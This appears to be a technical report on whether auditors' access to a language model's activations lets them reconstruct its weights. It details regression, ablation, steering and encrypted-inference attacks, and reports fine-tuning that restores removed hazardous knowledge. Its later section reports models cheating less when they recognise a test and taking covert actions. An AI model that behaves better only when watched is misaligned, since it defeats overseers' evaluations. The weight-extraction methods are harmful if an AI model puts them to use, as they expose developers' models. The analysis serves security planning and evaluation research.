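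Even these scores are hard to interpret exactly because the paper reports errors for only the four types of matrix in the table. Those matrices contain about 85 million of GPT-2's 124 million parameters and only about 19 million of Pythia-70m's 70 million. Nearly all the rest are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. If Li and colleagues used the original versions of those tables when they measured perplexity, their results depend partly on weights that were not reconstructed. This matters less for audits than for attacks on the encrypted systems, because an auditor who sees the residual stream can read the input table directly.

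### What the fine-tuning shows

After fine-tuning, the GPT-2 copy's perplexity is only 0.04 higher than the original's. Li and colleagues call this "near-lossless recovery", but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they don't report what text they used for fine-tuning, how much they used, or what hardware they ran it on. They do report that the fine-tuning took at most six minutes.

The meaning of the copy's perplexity of 21.15 depends on which text it trained on. GPT-2's developers left Wikipedia out of its training data, so a short period of training on WikiText would lower the original's perplexity too. If the copy trained on WikiText articles, its score shows that recovered weights with extra training on Wikipedia can match the original without that training. If it trained on unrelated text, the same score would show that the copy was very close to the original in general. Fine-tuning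 the original for the same six minutes would distinguish the two cases, as would testing both models on a different kind of text.

It is also unclear how much the recovered weights contributed to the final score. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) measures this for a different attack, which infers the weights of image classifiers from a chip's power consumption. The attack recovered all of an 11-layer network from 20,000 measurements, but even 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer one. The researchers kept the early layers they had recovered, reset the others, and measured how much training data the network needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Each additional recovered layer substantially reduced the data needed. A similar test on GPT-2 would train one copy from the recovered weights and another from random weights, then compare how much text each needed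 to reach the original's perplexity.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) warns against equating a match in behaviour with recovery of the weights. A copy can agree with the original on a test set without having its weights, and accurately recovered weight directions may still not make a useful model. In the GPT-2 results, for example, the weights before fine-tuning are mostly close to the original's but perform much worse, while the fine-tuned copy performs almost as well as the original on WikiText, perhaps with weights that have moved away from the original's. For a developer worried about theft, the fine-tuned score is the relevant one, since a thief would be willing to fine-tune, but it doesn't measure behaviour on rare inputs.

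### Why varied records should work better

Li and colleagues had to solve a harder regression problem than an auditor would. They sent the same prompt thousands of times to get nearly identical vectors, and the inputs differed only because the encrypted arithmetic makes small random errors in the last binary digit. Those errors start at about 0.000004 and grow somewhat as they pass through the model, but the inputs to each layer still point in almost the same direction, like (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) in the earlier example.

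The condition number was therefore very large. Li and colleagues discarded every direction whose singular value was less than a ten-millionth of the largest, so they accepted condition numbers of up to 10⁷. They compared this cut-off with four others on one layer of Pythia-70m.

| Largest condition number allowed | Difference per weight |
|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.0174 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0171 |
| 10⁷ | 0.0153 |
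| 10⁸ | 0.0161 |
| 10⁹ | 0.0183 |

A stricter truncation cut-off lets in less magnified noise but discards more real information. Even the best cut-off reduces the error only slightly, so truncation can't make up for inputs that barely vary. For comparison, Wang and colleagues found a condition number below 100 for ordinary text after removing extreme activations.

The experiments contain a further hint that varied inputs help. Lower numerical precision made the shuffled vectors harder to match and usually increased the errors in the weights, but in some cases the lowest precision gave the smallest errors. Li and colleagues attribute this to coarser arithmetic making the inputs more varied, which improved the conditioning.

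An auditor with unshuffled records wouldn't need to match them up and could use as many different prompts as the agreement allows. The auditor's bfloat16 values would be less precise. Just above 1, they are about 0.008 apart, some 2,000 times coarser than in the encrypted systems, which keep 18 binary digits after the point. But varied prompts change a typical entry by about its own size, which is hundreds of times the rounding error, so the gain in variety should far outweigh the loss of precision. This is a prediction from the regression formula, since Li and colleagues didn't test varied, unshuffled prompts.

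### Accuracy in larger models

The errors were generally larger in GPT-2 than in Pythia-70m, which Li and colleagues attribute to GPT-2's wider layers. They acknowledge that accuracy tends to fall as models grow. If the trend continued, a model with thousands of times as many parameters might be safe from the attack.

The decline may not continue for an auditor. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially when they differ in design and training data and one has twice as many blocks as the other. The regression formula also predicts no decline if the inputs are equally varied and the number of tokens grows in proportion to the width. A wider layer usually has smaller weights, but the extra tokens reduce the errors by the same proportion. The decline could therefore come from the nearly identical inputs. Depth is a more serious concern, because small errors in each block can add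 up as activations pass through the copy, and current models have several times as many blocks as GPT-2.

Part of the attention layer was also hard to recover. In some encrypted systems, the client sees the inputs to attention, the scores and shares, and the output, but not the queries, keys and values. Li and colleagues therefore had to solve for products of matrices. For the product of the value and output matrices in GPT-2, each output depends on 12 × 768 = 9,216 inputs, and the errors reached 0.14, compared with less than 0.004 in Pythia-70m.

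The published reconstructions did not recover the product of the query and key matrices. Estimating it in GPT-2 involves 768 × 768 = 589,824 unknowns for each head, far more than any other regression in the model. An auditor who sees only the residual stream and the attention patterns faces the same problem. Regression on attention shares works in theory, but these reconstructions did not demonstrate it, even in a small language model. An auditor who can also record queries and keys can avoid this regression.

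### Hidden layers read through a chip's debug port

Studies of chip security provide cleaner tests, but on much smaller networks. Many chips contain a scan chain, a circuit that lets engineers read internal registers while testing the chip. Someone with access to the scan chain can run a neural network on the chip, stop it and read the output of a hidden layer. They can't read the weights, which are stored outside the scan chain.

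Potluri and Aysu (2021), in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, simulated such an attack on six networks with 210 to 100,480 parameters, reading values only after ReLU. They searched for inputs that switched on the target neurons, then changed an input slightly and calculated a weight from the change in the output, rather than using regression. They used the same network designs as Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov's attack, which uses only final outputs, so the results show how much the extra access helps.

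| Parameters | Queries, outputs only | Largest error, outputs only | Queries, with hidden layers | Largest error, with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 66,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 450 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 4,020 | 370,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 8,200 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 43,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Across the six networks, access to hidden layers reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 40 to 150 and made the recovered weights more accurate. However, the tiny errors depend on 64-bit arithmetic, and the method requires choosing every number in the input, which an auditor who can only write prompts cannot do.

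Jiang, Potluri and Ho (2023), in *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used a method closer to an auditor's. They fed random inputs to 14 handwritten-digit recognition networks, recorded the output of every hidden layer and solved for the weights by ordinary least squares. The networks use the sigmoid function, which is one-to-one, so its input can be calculated from its output. The largest network has 2,048 hidden neurons and about 1.6 million parameters.

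The attack needed one more query than the widest layer had inputs, as expected from the rank condition. It took 785 queries for most of the networks and 2,049 for the largest, for which Potluri and Aysu's method needed 3.3 million. Twelve of the 14 copies had exactly the same accuracy as the originals at classifying digits. Of the other two, one lost about 0.1 percentage points and one fell from 97.06% to 96.1%. On five of the deeper networks, the older method's copies did no better than guessing among the ten digits.

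The attack sometimes produced an accurate copy without recovering the original weights. In the deeper networks, many neurons gave values extremely close to 0 or 1 on every random input, so the records covered too few directions to determine the weights. In one network with three hidden layers, the inputs to the third layer covered only 46 of the 65 directions needed, counting the bias. Many sets of weights fitted those records, and Jiang and colleagues chose the set with the smallest weights. The copy matched the original's accuracy of 97.21%, but they acknowledge that such a copy may behave differently on other inputs.

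They also tried using fewer queries than the rank condition requires. With 550 instead of 785, most of the copies they tested were about 90% accurate. Recognising digits is an easy task that tolerates large errors in the weights, so this result is weak evidence about language models. But it shows that an attacker can still make a useful copy when the query limit is just below the minimum.

### Models with more than a billion parameters

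No published study has reconstructed a model with more than a billion parameters from its activations. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the nearest case, an attack on Llama 3 8B. The attack applies to models that run on a customer's own device with the rows and columns of their weight matrices reordered. A small piece of trusted hardware keeps the order secret and adds noise to some activations before the customer can see them. To save time, the hardware makes all its noise by combining a small, fixed set of vectors.

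Saini and colleagues collected enough activations to identify the directions that the noise occupied and work out the secret order. They recovered one layer's secrets in about six minutes and report that the attack also works for models with 405 billion parameters. But the attacker has the scrambled weights from the start and only needs to recover the secret orders. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, the two orders cover 4,096 and 14,336 entries and fit in less than 30 kilobytes. An auditor would have to recover the layer's weights themselves, which take about 436 megabytes.

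Attacks that see only a model's outputs have achieved less. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) reports recovering one complete block, without the position information that real models use. Khilar describes only the last layer of large commercial models as recoverable. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery "impractical for billion-parameter models", but it is judging extraction attacks in general and doesn't calculate what someone with full records of activations could do.

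The lack of a larger demonstration reflects researchers' choice of models more than a limit on what is possible. Li and colleagues chose Pythia-70m and GPT-2 because models of that size are common in work on encrypted inference. The size of each regression depends on the width of one layer, and although Llama 3 8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2, its widest layer has only 4.7 times as many inputs. With ten times the minimum number of tokens, its largest regression takes about 30 trillion multiplications, which a data-centre GPU can do in seconds.

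It is less certain that the assembled copy would work. Errors could build up across its 32 blocks, the activations would be recorded as 16-bit numbers instead of the more precise ones in the published experiments, and ordinary prompts might hardly use some directions. Since the weights of Llama 3 8B are public, a researcher could find out by recording about 51 GB of activations, solving for each matrix, and comparing the copy's weights and behaviour with the original's.

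## What changes when the auditor can also alter activations

Ordinary prompts leave some of a layer's input directions almost unused, and an auditor with read-only access can only try other text. An auditor who can set the layer's input directly can choose the inputs that make its weights easiest to recover. How much this helps depends on which activations the auditor may change and what the interface returns.

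### Writing a layer's input

An auditor who can replace the input of a linear layer and record the output can recover the layer's bias and its weight matrix *W*. An input of all zeros returns the bias. An input with a 1 in the first entry and zeros elsewhere returns the bias plus the first row of *W*, which contains the weights on the first input, so subtracting the bias gives that row. Moving the 1 to each of the other entries gives the remaining rows in the same way, so a layer with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 records. A linear layer processes each token separately, so the auditor can collect many records from one long prompt by writing a different vector at each position.

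For the earlier layer with four weights and no bias, the whole reconstruction takes two lines:

(1, 0) gives (2, 0.5)
(0, 1) gives (−1, 3)

The first output's weights are 2 and −1, and the second's are 0.5 and 3. Misreading one output by 0.01 now changes one weight by 0.01. With the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the same error changed two weights by 1 each.

Altering activations doesn't lower the minimum of *d* + 1 records, but it makes the recovered weights more accurate. In the earlier estimate for a layer with 4,096 inputs, even a million tokens of ordinary text left an error of about 1% in the weakest direction. If the auditor writes the inputs, 4,096 positions can give every weight exactly, provided the layer has no bias and its weights and activations use the same 16-bit format. Multiplying a stored weight by 1 and adding zeros then causes no rounding.

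Written inputs also reveal weights that the recorded inputs never use. The third layer of Jiang and colleagues' digit-recognition network received inputs in only 46 of 65 directions, but 65 written inputs would determine all of that layer's weights. They would also reveal the 1,792 weights that stayed hidden in Khilar's toy model. Those weights don't affect the toy model's behaviour, but in a real model a direction that ordinary text barely uses might matter for an unusual prompt.

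Choosing the inputs to a layer is much more useful than choosing the inputs to the whole network. An auditor who can write to each layer doesn't need to search for network inputs that isolate one neuron at a time, as Potluri and Aysu's attack through a chip's debug port had to. On the network with the 46 directions, Jiang and colleagues found that the attack used 471,882 queries and still failed.

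### From the residual stream to the layer

Many interfaces let an auditor change the residual stream but not the normalised vector that enters the next linear layer. Normalisation by the root mean square discards the written vector's length and keeps its direction. In the worked example, writing either (1, 0) or (5, 0) to the stream before the feed-forward network sends (1.414, 0) into the first layer, and the two neurons receive 1.828 and −0.914. Writing (0, 0) sends (0, 0) into the layer, because software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the neurons receive only their biases, −1 and 0.5. Subtracting these biases from the earlier values and dividing by 1.414 gives 2 and −1, the two neurons' weights on the first entry.

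The factor is √*d* for *d* entries, or 64 for a width of 4,096. The learned scale for each entry stays combined with the weights, as in a read-only reconstruction.

If the normalisation also subtracts the mean, the auditor recovers each row of *W*, after scaling, only relative to the average row. That average has no effect on the model. The auditor can't recover it by writing to the stream, but can by writing after the normalisation step.

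The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a linear function of its normalised input. In later blocks, however, ordinary prompts probably give that token nearly identical normalised inputs. An auditor who can overwrite the token's vector can vary these inputs, and *d* runs then give the sum, over all heads, of each head's value matrix times its output matrix. Switching off all heads but one gives this product for the remaining head.

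Writing inputs also helps the auditor recover the query-key product *M*, which the published reconstructions of GPT-2 did not recover. In a head without biases or rotary embedding, suppose the auditor sets the current token's normalised vector to 1 in entry *i* and 0 elsewhere, one earlier token's vector to 1 in entry *j* and 0 elsewhere, and another earlier token's vector to all zeros. Dividing the first earlier token's attention share by the second's and taking the logarithm gives the entry of *M* in row *i* and column *j*. In practice the auditor would write numbers larger than 1 to keep the difference well above rounding error. One query can attend to hundreds of such keys at once, so a head with 768 inputs needs 768 written queries instead of a regression with 589,824 unknowns. Rotary embedding gives each distance between tokens its own *M*, so in that case it is more practical to read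 the queries and keys directly.

The non-linear function in the feed-forward network remains an obstacle if the auditor can read and write only the stream. With ReLU, the auditor can now search for inputs at which a neuron switches on or off, because the output's slope changes there in proportion to that neuron's outgoing weights. But 16-bit rounding still interferes with the search, and smooth functions such as SiLU have no abrupt change in slope to find.

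### Cancelling the non-linear function

An auditor who can change values before and after ReLU can cancel its effect. In the worked example, the two neurons have values of 2 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the second into zero. If the auditor adds 10 to both values before ReLU, they become 12 and 9.5, which ReLU doesn't change. The auditor then subtracts 10 from both, so the second layer receives 2 and −0.5. The block now acts as a chain of linear layers, and the network's output changes from (1, −1) to (−0.5, −1.5).

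*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) used this trick against encrypted inference. In the systems it attacked, the client can't read hidden values because the client and server each hold only one part of every value, and neither part reveals anything alone. If the true value is −0.5, the server might hold a random number, 7.3, and the client −7.8. But a dishonest client can report 2.2 instead of −7.8, which changes the hidden value to 9.5. After the ReLU step, the client subtracts 10 from its new part. The server can't detect either change.

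A large negative shift to the inputs of a ReLU layer sets every output to zero. The client can then add any vector to those zeros to choose the next layer's input. It does not need to read any activations, because it can solve for the weights from the model's final scores.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack on outputs alone, by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. The earlier attack used just over 310 queries per parameter on its smallest network and about 30 on its largest, which had 100,480 parameters. An attack using one query per parameter would therefore need about 310 times fewer queries on the smallest network, which matches the upper figure, and about 30 times fewer on the largest.

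*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) lists *Muse* in a comparison of attacks at 1/*n* queries per parameter, where *n* appears to be the number of classes. That fits the algebra, because each query to a model that returns *n* scores gives *n* equations.

In their conference slides for *MUSE*, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues state that the attack recovers weights perfectly and that the work required depends on the number of parameters rather than the depth. They report testing networks with 60 times as many parameters as in the earlier work, or about six million if they are comparing with its largest network. They also report testing networks 100 times deeper, whereas Chen and Fan give ten layers as the greatest depth in their comparison.

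The trick should carry over to language models with some loss of accuracy. SiLU causes little of this loss because it is almost a straight line for large positive inputs, turning 10 into 9.9995. Rounding causes more, since bfloat16 values near 10 are 0.06 apart, so adding 10 and then subtracting it erases small differences. The encrypted systems avoid this problem by using a number format in which additions are exact.

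### Reading hidden values from class labels

*Muse* relies on the model's scores, but Chen and Fan showed that a client who can shift hidden values needs only the name of the winning class. They first find an input on which two classes tie, so that almost any change inside the network breaks the tie. They then use the tie to measure one hidden value at a time.

The second neuron in the worked example has a value of −0.5 before ReLU. Adding 0.4 leaves the ReLU output at zero, so the tie holds. Adding 0.6 makes the output 0.1 and breaks the tie. By repeatedly halving the interval, the client finds that the tie breaks above 0.5 and concludes that the value is −0.5. For a positive value such as 2, the client subtracts an amount before ReLU and adds it back afterwards. The two changes cancel until the amount exceeds 2.

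Once the client can measure hidden values, it recovers each layer with chosen inputs. An all-zero input gives the biases, and an input with one non-zero entry gives the weights on that entry. Chen and Fan tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. The attack averaged 45.8 queries per parameter, or about 536 million for the whole model. The average relative error was 0.004% for weights and 0.0007% for biases.

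An auditor who can alter activations can measure each layer separately, so errors in one layer don't affect the next. The auditor can also recover the original weights instead of an equivalent copy, because choosing which neuron to shift and by how much fixes the neurons' order and scale. The last layer is an exception because class labels depend only on differences between scores. Adding the same number to every class's weight for a given input to that layer changes nothing the auditor can see.

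ResNet-18 is far smaller than a current language model, and the method relies heavily on ReLU. Chen and Fan suggest that the method would extend to activation functions that are linear over part of their range, by moving values into that part, but they didn't test this.

### Defences that block edits but expose values

Later encrypted systems check that the client hasn't altered its part of each hidden value. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) made these checks much more efficient than those in the defence Lehmkuhl and colleagues had proposed. Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026), in *CRISP*, agree that the checks stop the *Muse* attack, but found that combining *SIMC* with one type of optimisation could expose the inputs and outputs of the non-linear steps. The client could then recover the weights by ordinary least squares, without altering anything.

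In a test on one fully connected layer of a seven-layer image network, the regression had a reported mean squared error below 0.0001. That allows a typical error of up to 0.01 per weight, which could be small or large relative to the layer's weights. The result still matters for designing audit access, because a ban on editing activations doesn't protect a layer whose inputs and outputs the auditor can read.

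Shuffling the entries of each activation vector is also a weaker defence when the auditor can edit activations. Li and colleagues relied on random arithmetic errors to change activations slightly, because a prompt can't change by a tiny amount. An auditor could add a tiny vector instead. Chen and Fan estimate that shuffling makes their attack harder only by a constant factor.

### Interventions when only text or logits come back

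Auditors mostly use four kinds of intervention. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream, usually at one layer. Patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Ablation switches off a component, such as an attention head or a neuron. Free writing lets the auditor set any activation to any value.

If the auditor gets back only text, the amount of information in each token limits all four. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, about the size of one 16-bit weight. The blocks of Llama 3 70B contain 68.5 billion weights, so recovering them from text takes at least 66 billion generated tokens, whatever the auditor changes inside the model. At the rate Chen and Fan measured, recovery would take about 3 trillion queries. With read-only access to every linear layer, the minimum is 28,672 tokens. Intervention access that returns only text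 is therefore a much smaller risk to the weights than exporting raw activations.

Returning the full logits raises the risk. The logits of Llama 3 70B contain at most 8,192 independent numbers per token, the width of its residual stream. If each number supplied one useful equation, as in *Muse*, an auditor who can write activations freely would recover the blocks' weights from about 8.4 million tokens, still about 290 times the read-only minimum.

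An auditor who can add vectors to the residual stream can recover the model's last layer, the unembedding matrix. The auditor adds a very long vector that points along one entry of the stream. Each block normalises its input, so its output stays roughly the same size however long the added vector is. The final normalised vector then points almost entirely along the chosen entry, and the logits give that entry's row of the unembedding matrix. For Llama 3 70B, 8,192 runs, one per entry, give the whole matrix. Without steering, the logits leave an unknown rotation or reflection in the recovered matrix, which this method removes.

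An interface can also reveal activations without its designers intending it, even if it forbids returning them directly. If auditors can run custom functions that copy a hidden vector into the final stream position, and they know the unembedding matrix, they can work out the vector from the logits.

### Interventions when activations come back too

Patching a whole stream vector adds little to a regression on the next layer, because that layer receives an input the auditor could have recorded from the other prompt. Patching single neurons or heads can help by separating values that normally move together. For example, the inputs (1, 1) and (3, 3.01), taken as the rows of a matrix, have a condition number of about 2,000. Swapping their second entries gives (1, 3.01) and (3, 1), which have a condition number of about 2.

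Ablation, or switching off parts of the model, helps most when the records contain only the residual stream. If the auditor switches off every neuron in a ReLU feed-forward network, the output is the last layer's bias. If one neuron is left on, the output is that bias plus a multiple of the neuron's outgoing weights. Once the auditor knows these weights for every neuron, it can leave on a few thousand neurons at a time, calculate their values from the output, and find their incoming weights by regression. For a ReLU network with the same dimensions as Llama 3 70B's, this would take a few hundred thousand token positions per block. A gated network like Llama's also needs a small non-linear fit for each neuron. If the auditor can switch off only whole attention heads, it can separate the heads' outputs, but this doesn't help recover the feed-forward weights.

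When the auditor steers at a single layer using a vector with a very large norm, the residual stream carries that vector through all the later blocks, and each block normalises it to nearly the same input. One steering point near the start of the model can therefore supply almost ideal inputs to every query, key, value and feed-forward input matrix after it. In Llama 3 70B, those matrices contain about 65% of each block's weights. The auditor would still need regression for the attention output and feed-forward output matrices, because steering doesn't set their inputs directly. An interface that offers only a few preset vectors, or limits their norm, is much less useful to the auditor.

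An auditor who can set activations freely can give every matrix ideal inputs. The auditor already knows these inputs and therefore only has to log the outputs, at as many positions as the matrix has input dimensions. This comes to one number per weight, or 137 GB for Llama 3 70B. A complete read-only recording takes 498 GB at the minimum number of tokens and about 5 TB at ten times the minimum. Setting activations freely therefore shrinks the export by a factor of 3.6 to 36, and it gives more accurate weights.

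The table ranks the interventions from least to most revealing, assuming the auditor gets activations back. The figures for language models are calculated from the algebra. The measurements come from encrypted inference on much smaller networks, where clients could shift values throughout the model but saw only scores or labels.

| Intervention | Only text comes back | Activations come back too | Evidence |
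|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | At most 17 bits per token | Little gain from whole vectors; better conditioning from single neurons or heads | Derived |
| Ablation | Same limit | Large gain if only the stream is visible and single neurons can be switched off | Derived |
| Steering with any vector at one layer | Same limit; with full logits, the unembedding matrix | Almost ideal inputs for about 65% of the weights in later blocks | Derived |
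| Free writing | Same limit; about 46 queries per parameter on ResNet-18 | Every weight, with 3.6 to 36 times less data than read-only access | Text limit and data savings derived; query rate measured by Chen and Fan from labels |

Letting the auditor edit activations raises the risk only moderately if the developer already exports the inputs and outputs of every linear layer, because regression on varied prompts should recover most of the weights anyway. It raises the risk much more if the developer exports only the residual stream. With read-only access to the stream, the auditor can train only an imperfect copy of each block, but an auditor who can switch single neurons on and off could recover the weights themselves.

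## How activation access compares with handing over the weights

A weights file gives its holder the whole model at once. Someone with activation records has to solve for the weights, which is possible only if the records cover the right observation points for enough tokens. During the export, the developer can see how much data is leaving its servers and stop the transfer.

Auditors who keep to their agreement can do less with activation records than with a weights file. A weights file lets them fine-tune the model or run it privately. To do either from activation records, they would have to break the agreement and reconstruct the weights.

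### Five arrangements side by side

The table is for a model the size of Llama 3 70B. The transfer times are based on a one-gigabit-per-second connection and the export sizes calculated above. The three middle rows are based on raw export.

| Arrangement | What a holder can copy | Transfer time | What the developer can log | What withdrawing access does | Unobserved running or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
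| Text only | Behaviour, by training another model on the answers | Depends on the number of answers | Prompts and answers | Ends the querying | Of an imitation only |
| Residual stream at a few layers | An imitation of the blocks between them; sometimes the first or last layer | About 3 days per layer for 2 billion tokens | Prompts and exported vectors | Ends the export; the holder keeps earlier vectors | Of an imitation only |
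| Complete read-only access | Nearly all weights, as an equivalent copy | 1 to 11 hours | Prompts and exported vectors | Ends the export; the holder keeps earlier vectors | Yes, after reconstruction |
| Complete reading plus free writing | Every weight | About 20 minutes | Prompts, edits and exported vectors | Ends the export; the holder keeps earlier vectors | Yes, after reconstruction |
| Weights file | Every weight | About 20 minutes | The download | Nothing | Yes, immediately |

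Even access to a model's text output carries some risk. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on answers it collected from OpenAI's models (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). This training, called distillation, copies a model's abilities rather than its weights. It takes a great many queries, which gives the developer a chance to notice.

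The estimate for the residual stream assumes 2 billion tokens of hidden states, the amount Cheng and colleagues used to train new attention layers. At the width of Llama 3 70B, that would be 33 TB per layer. Copying whole blocks would probably take more data, because Cheng and colleagues replaced only the attention layers.

With complete read-only access, downloading the activations takes an hour at the minimum number of tokens and 11 hours at ten times the minimum. The regressions would add about an hour on one data-centre GPU. A real attempt would take longer because the copy would probably need fine-tuning, but the time needed is still closer to days than to months. If the auditor can also write activations freely, the export shrinks to the size of the weights file and takes no longer to download than the weights would.

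A developer can't log what happens to activations after export. An auditor who runs a regression on them does so on their own computers, so the developer can't distinguish it from training a probe.

### One leak or many small ones

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone then published the full model, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues use the case as an example of accidental exposure. Withdrawing access doesn't help once a file is on such a network, because nobody can recall the copies.

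Someone with the weights can also remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to restore it by fine-tuning. For every method, fine-tuning with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples raised the score on a biology test by at least ten percentage points. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that cheap techniques make this kind of tampering increasingly accessible. Safeguards outside the model, such as filters on prompts and answers, don't come with the weights.

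Reconstructed weights would allow the same things, even with small errors.

Activation records reveal the weights gradually but unevenly. In Llama 3 70B, exact records of the first 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens, or about 11 pages of text, determine six of the seven matrices in each block, which contain 73% of that block's weights. A complete log of these tokens takes about 19 minutes to transfer, so an auditor with unrestricted export could have most of the model before anyone reviewed the first day's log.

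Records from separate audits can be combined, so a limit that resets with each audit may not prevent a reconstruction. Replacing the model between audits helps somewhat, because records from two versions don't fit a single set of weights, but it helps less if the new version is only a fine-tune of the old one.

A complete log is dangerous even if the auditor is honest, because anyone who steals it can run the regression. The auditor's storage therefore needs the same protection as a weights file. Hurel and colleagues give examples of outside companies losing control of sensitive material through mistakes or theft. A contractor working for Anthropic left open a folder that listed websites for use in fine-tuning. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot, which many companies had connected to their Salesforce systems, and used them to extract large volumes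 of customer data. Neither case involved activations, but a trusted auditor could lose a log in similar ways.

### Two claims about equivalence

Activation access is equivalent, or close to equivalent, to having the weights only when the auditor exports complete records as raw numbers and no limit stops them before they have enough. Even then, the auditor has to wait hours or days, the export is logged, the recovered weights contain some numerical error, and the developer may intervene. The evidence is algebra and experiments on models no larger than GPT-2. It doesn't include a demonstration on a current model, but the attack needs so little computing that the evidence is enough for a developer to plan on.

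The claim is false for most narrower kinds of access, such as residual stream vectors from one middle layer, probe accuracy over many prompts, or steering that returns only text.

An API (a software interface for using a hosted model) prevents an auditor from copying the weights file, but whether it also prevents reconstruction of the weights depends on what it returns. Charnock and colleagues write that the risks of white-box access "can be reduced through APIs", which comes close to claiming that activation access is safe because the weights never leave the developer's servers.

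Exporting all raw activations serves both developers and honest auditors poorly. The developer risks giving a dishonest auditor almost everything a weights file would provide. An honest auditor receives a very large set of recordings but can't fine-tune the model, try a new prompt without asking, or repeat the audit after access ends. Letting the auditor run chosen analyses on the developer's servers would be more useful to an honest auditor and less risky for the developer.

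### What an auditor can establish

Some important tests need only text, with no access to a model's internals. One example is an experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small, covering one environment and taking only a couple of days.

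It also illustrates a problem for audits that rely on text. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes this the main argument for giving outside evaluators access to activations. Apollo specialises in evaluating AI models for deception, so it would use this access itself.

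In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the o3 model's written reasoning and measured how often the model then took covert actions. Removing passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results support a causal link between recognising a test and behaving well. An outside evaluator could repeat the experiment without access to activations, using an interface that shows the full reasoning and allows edits to it.

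Written reasoning misses cases in which a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found written signs of test awareness in 0.8% of cases. Probes and a tool that translates activations into text found unwritten signs in 6.5%. The 6.5% figure depends on how well those tools work, since there is no independent record of what the model recognised. But a gap that large is a good reason to examine the model's internals, and these tools can work from the residual stream at one or a few layers.

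Steering then tests whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed internal directions associated with recognising a test in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent "steerable endpoint" whenever a developer uses this method itself. This is one of the safest requests an auditor can make for the security of the weights, because the developer can supply the vectors and return only text.

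Che and colleagues tested tampering more broadly, attacking 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five methods that search for prompts and six that alter activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on the biology test for three of the eight removal methods. The original model scored 70%, and random guessing among four options would score 25%.

| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
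|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

An auditor limited to prompts might conclude that representation rerouting had removed knowledge from a model when it had only made that knowledge hard to reach. This mistake matters most if someone might steal or publish the weights. If users can only prompt the model, results from the best tampering attack may overstate the danger.

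The strongest results come from changing weights, although the results are often cited in support of access to activations. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and on 60 of 65 against secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Attacks on activations were mainly useful for prediction, because models vulnerable to them also tended to be vulnerable to prompts. The correlations were weaker for AISI's secret attacks, and the paper highlights only pruning (deleting weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text as still clearly predictive. Adding tampering results to a statistical model of the worst prompt attack raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement is useful but modest, and all 65 models derive from a single 8-billion-parameter original.

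An auditor can get much of this benefit without receiving the weights. The developer can run fine-tuning on its own servers and let the auditor query the fine-tuned model. It can also calculate which changes to the activations are most effective and return only the model's score.

| Audit task | Least access needed | Needs raw export? |
|---|---|---|
| See whether behaviour changes when the prompt mentions a test | Text | No |
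| See whether editing the reasoning changes behaviour | Text, with reasoning the auditor can edit | No |
| Detect test awareness that the model doesn't write down | Residual stream at one or a few layers | Only to develop new probes elsewhere |
| See whether suppressing that awareness changes behaviour | Steering at a few layers, with text returned | No |
| Look for suppressed knowledge by altering activations | Writing to the stream, and gradients | No |
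| Trace an answer through individual heads and neurons | Observation inside every block, or ablation | Not if the tracing runs on the developer's servers |
| Estimate what a thief could do by fine-tuning | A fine-tuning service or the weights | No |
| Repeat the audit later without the developer's help | Weights file | Not applicable |

Only the tracing task needs nearly complete observation. Someone studying one behaviour can often narrow it down to a few layers and record only those. A request for every activation in every block on varied text needs a specific justification, because few audit questions depend on such complete records and they are what someone would need to reconstruct the weights by regression.

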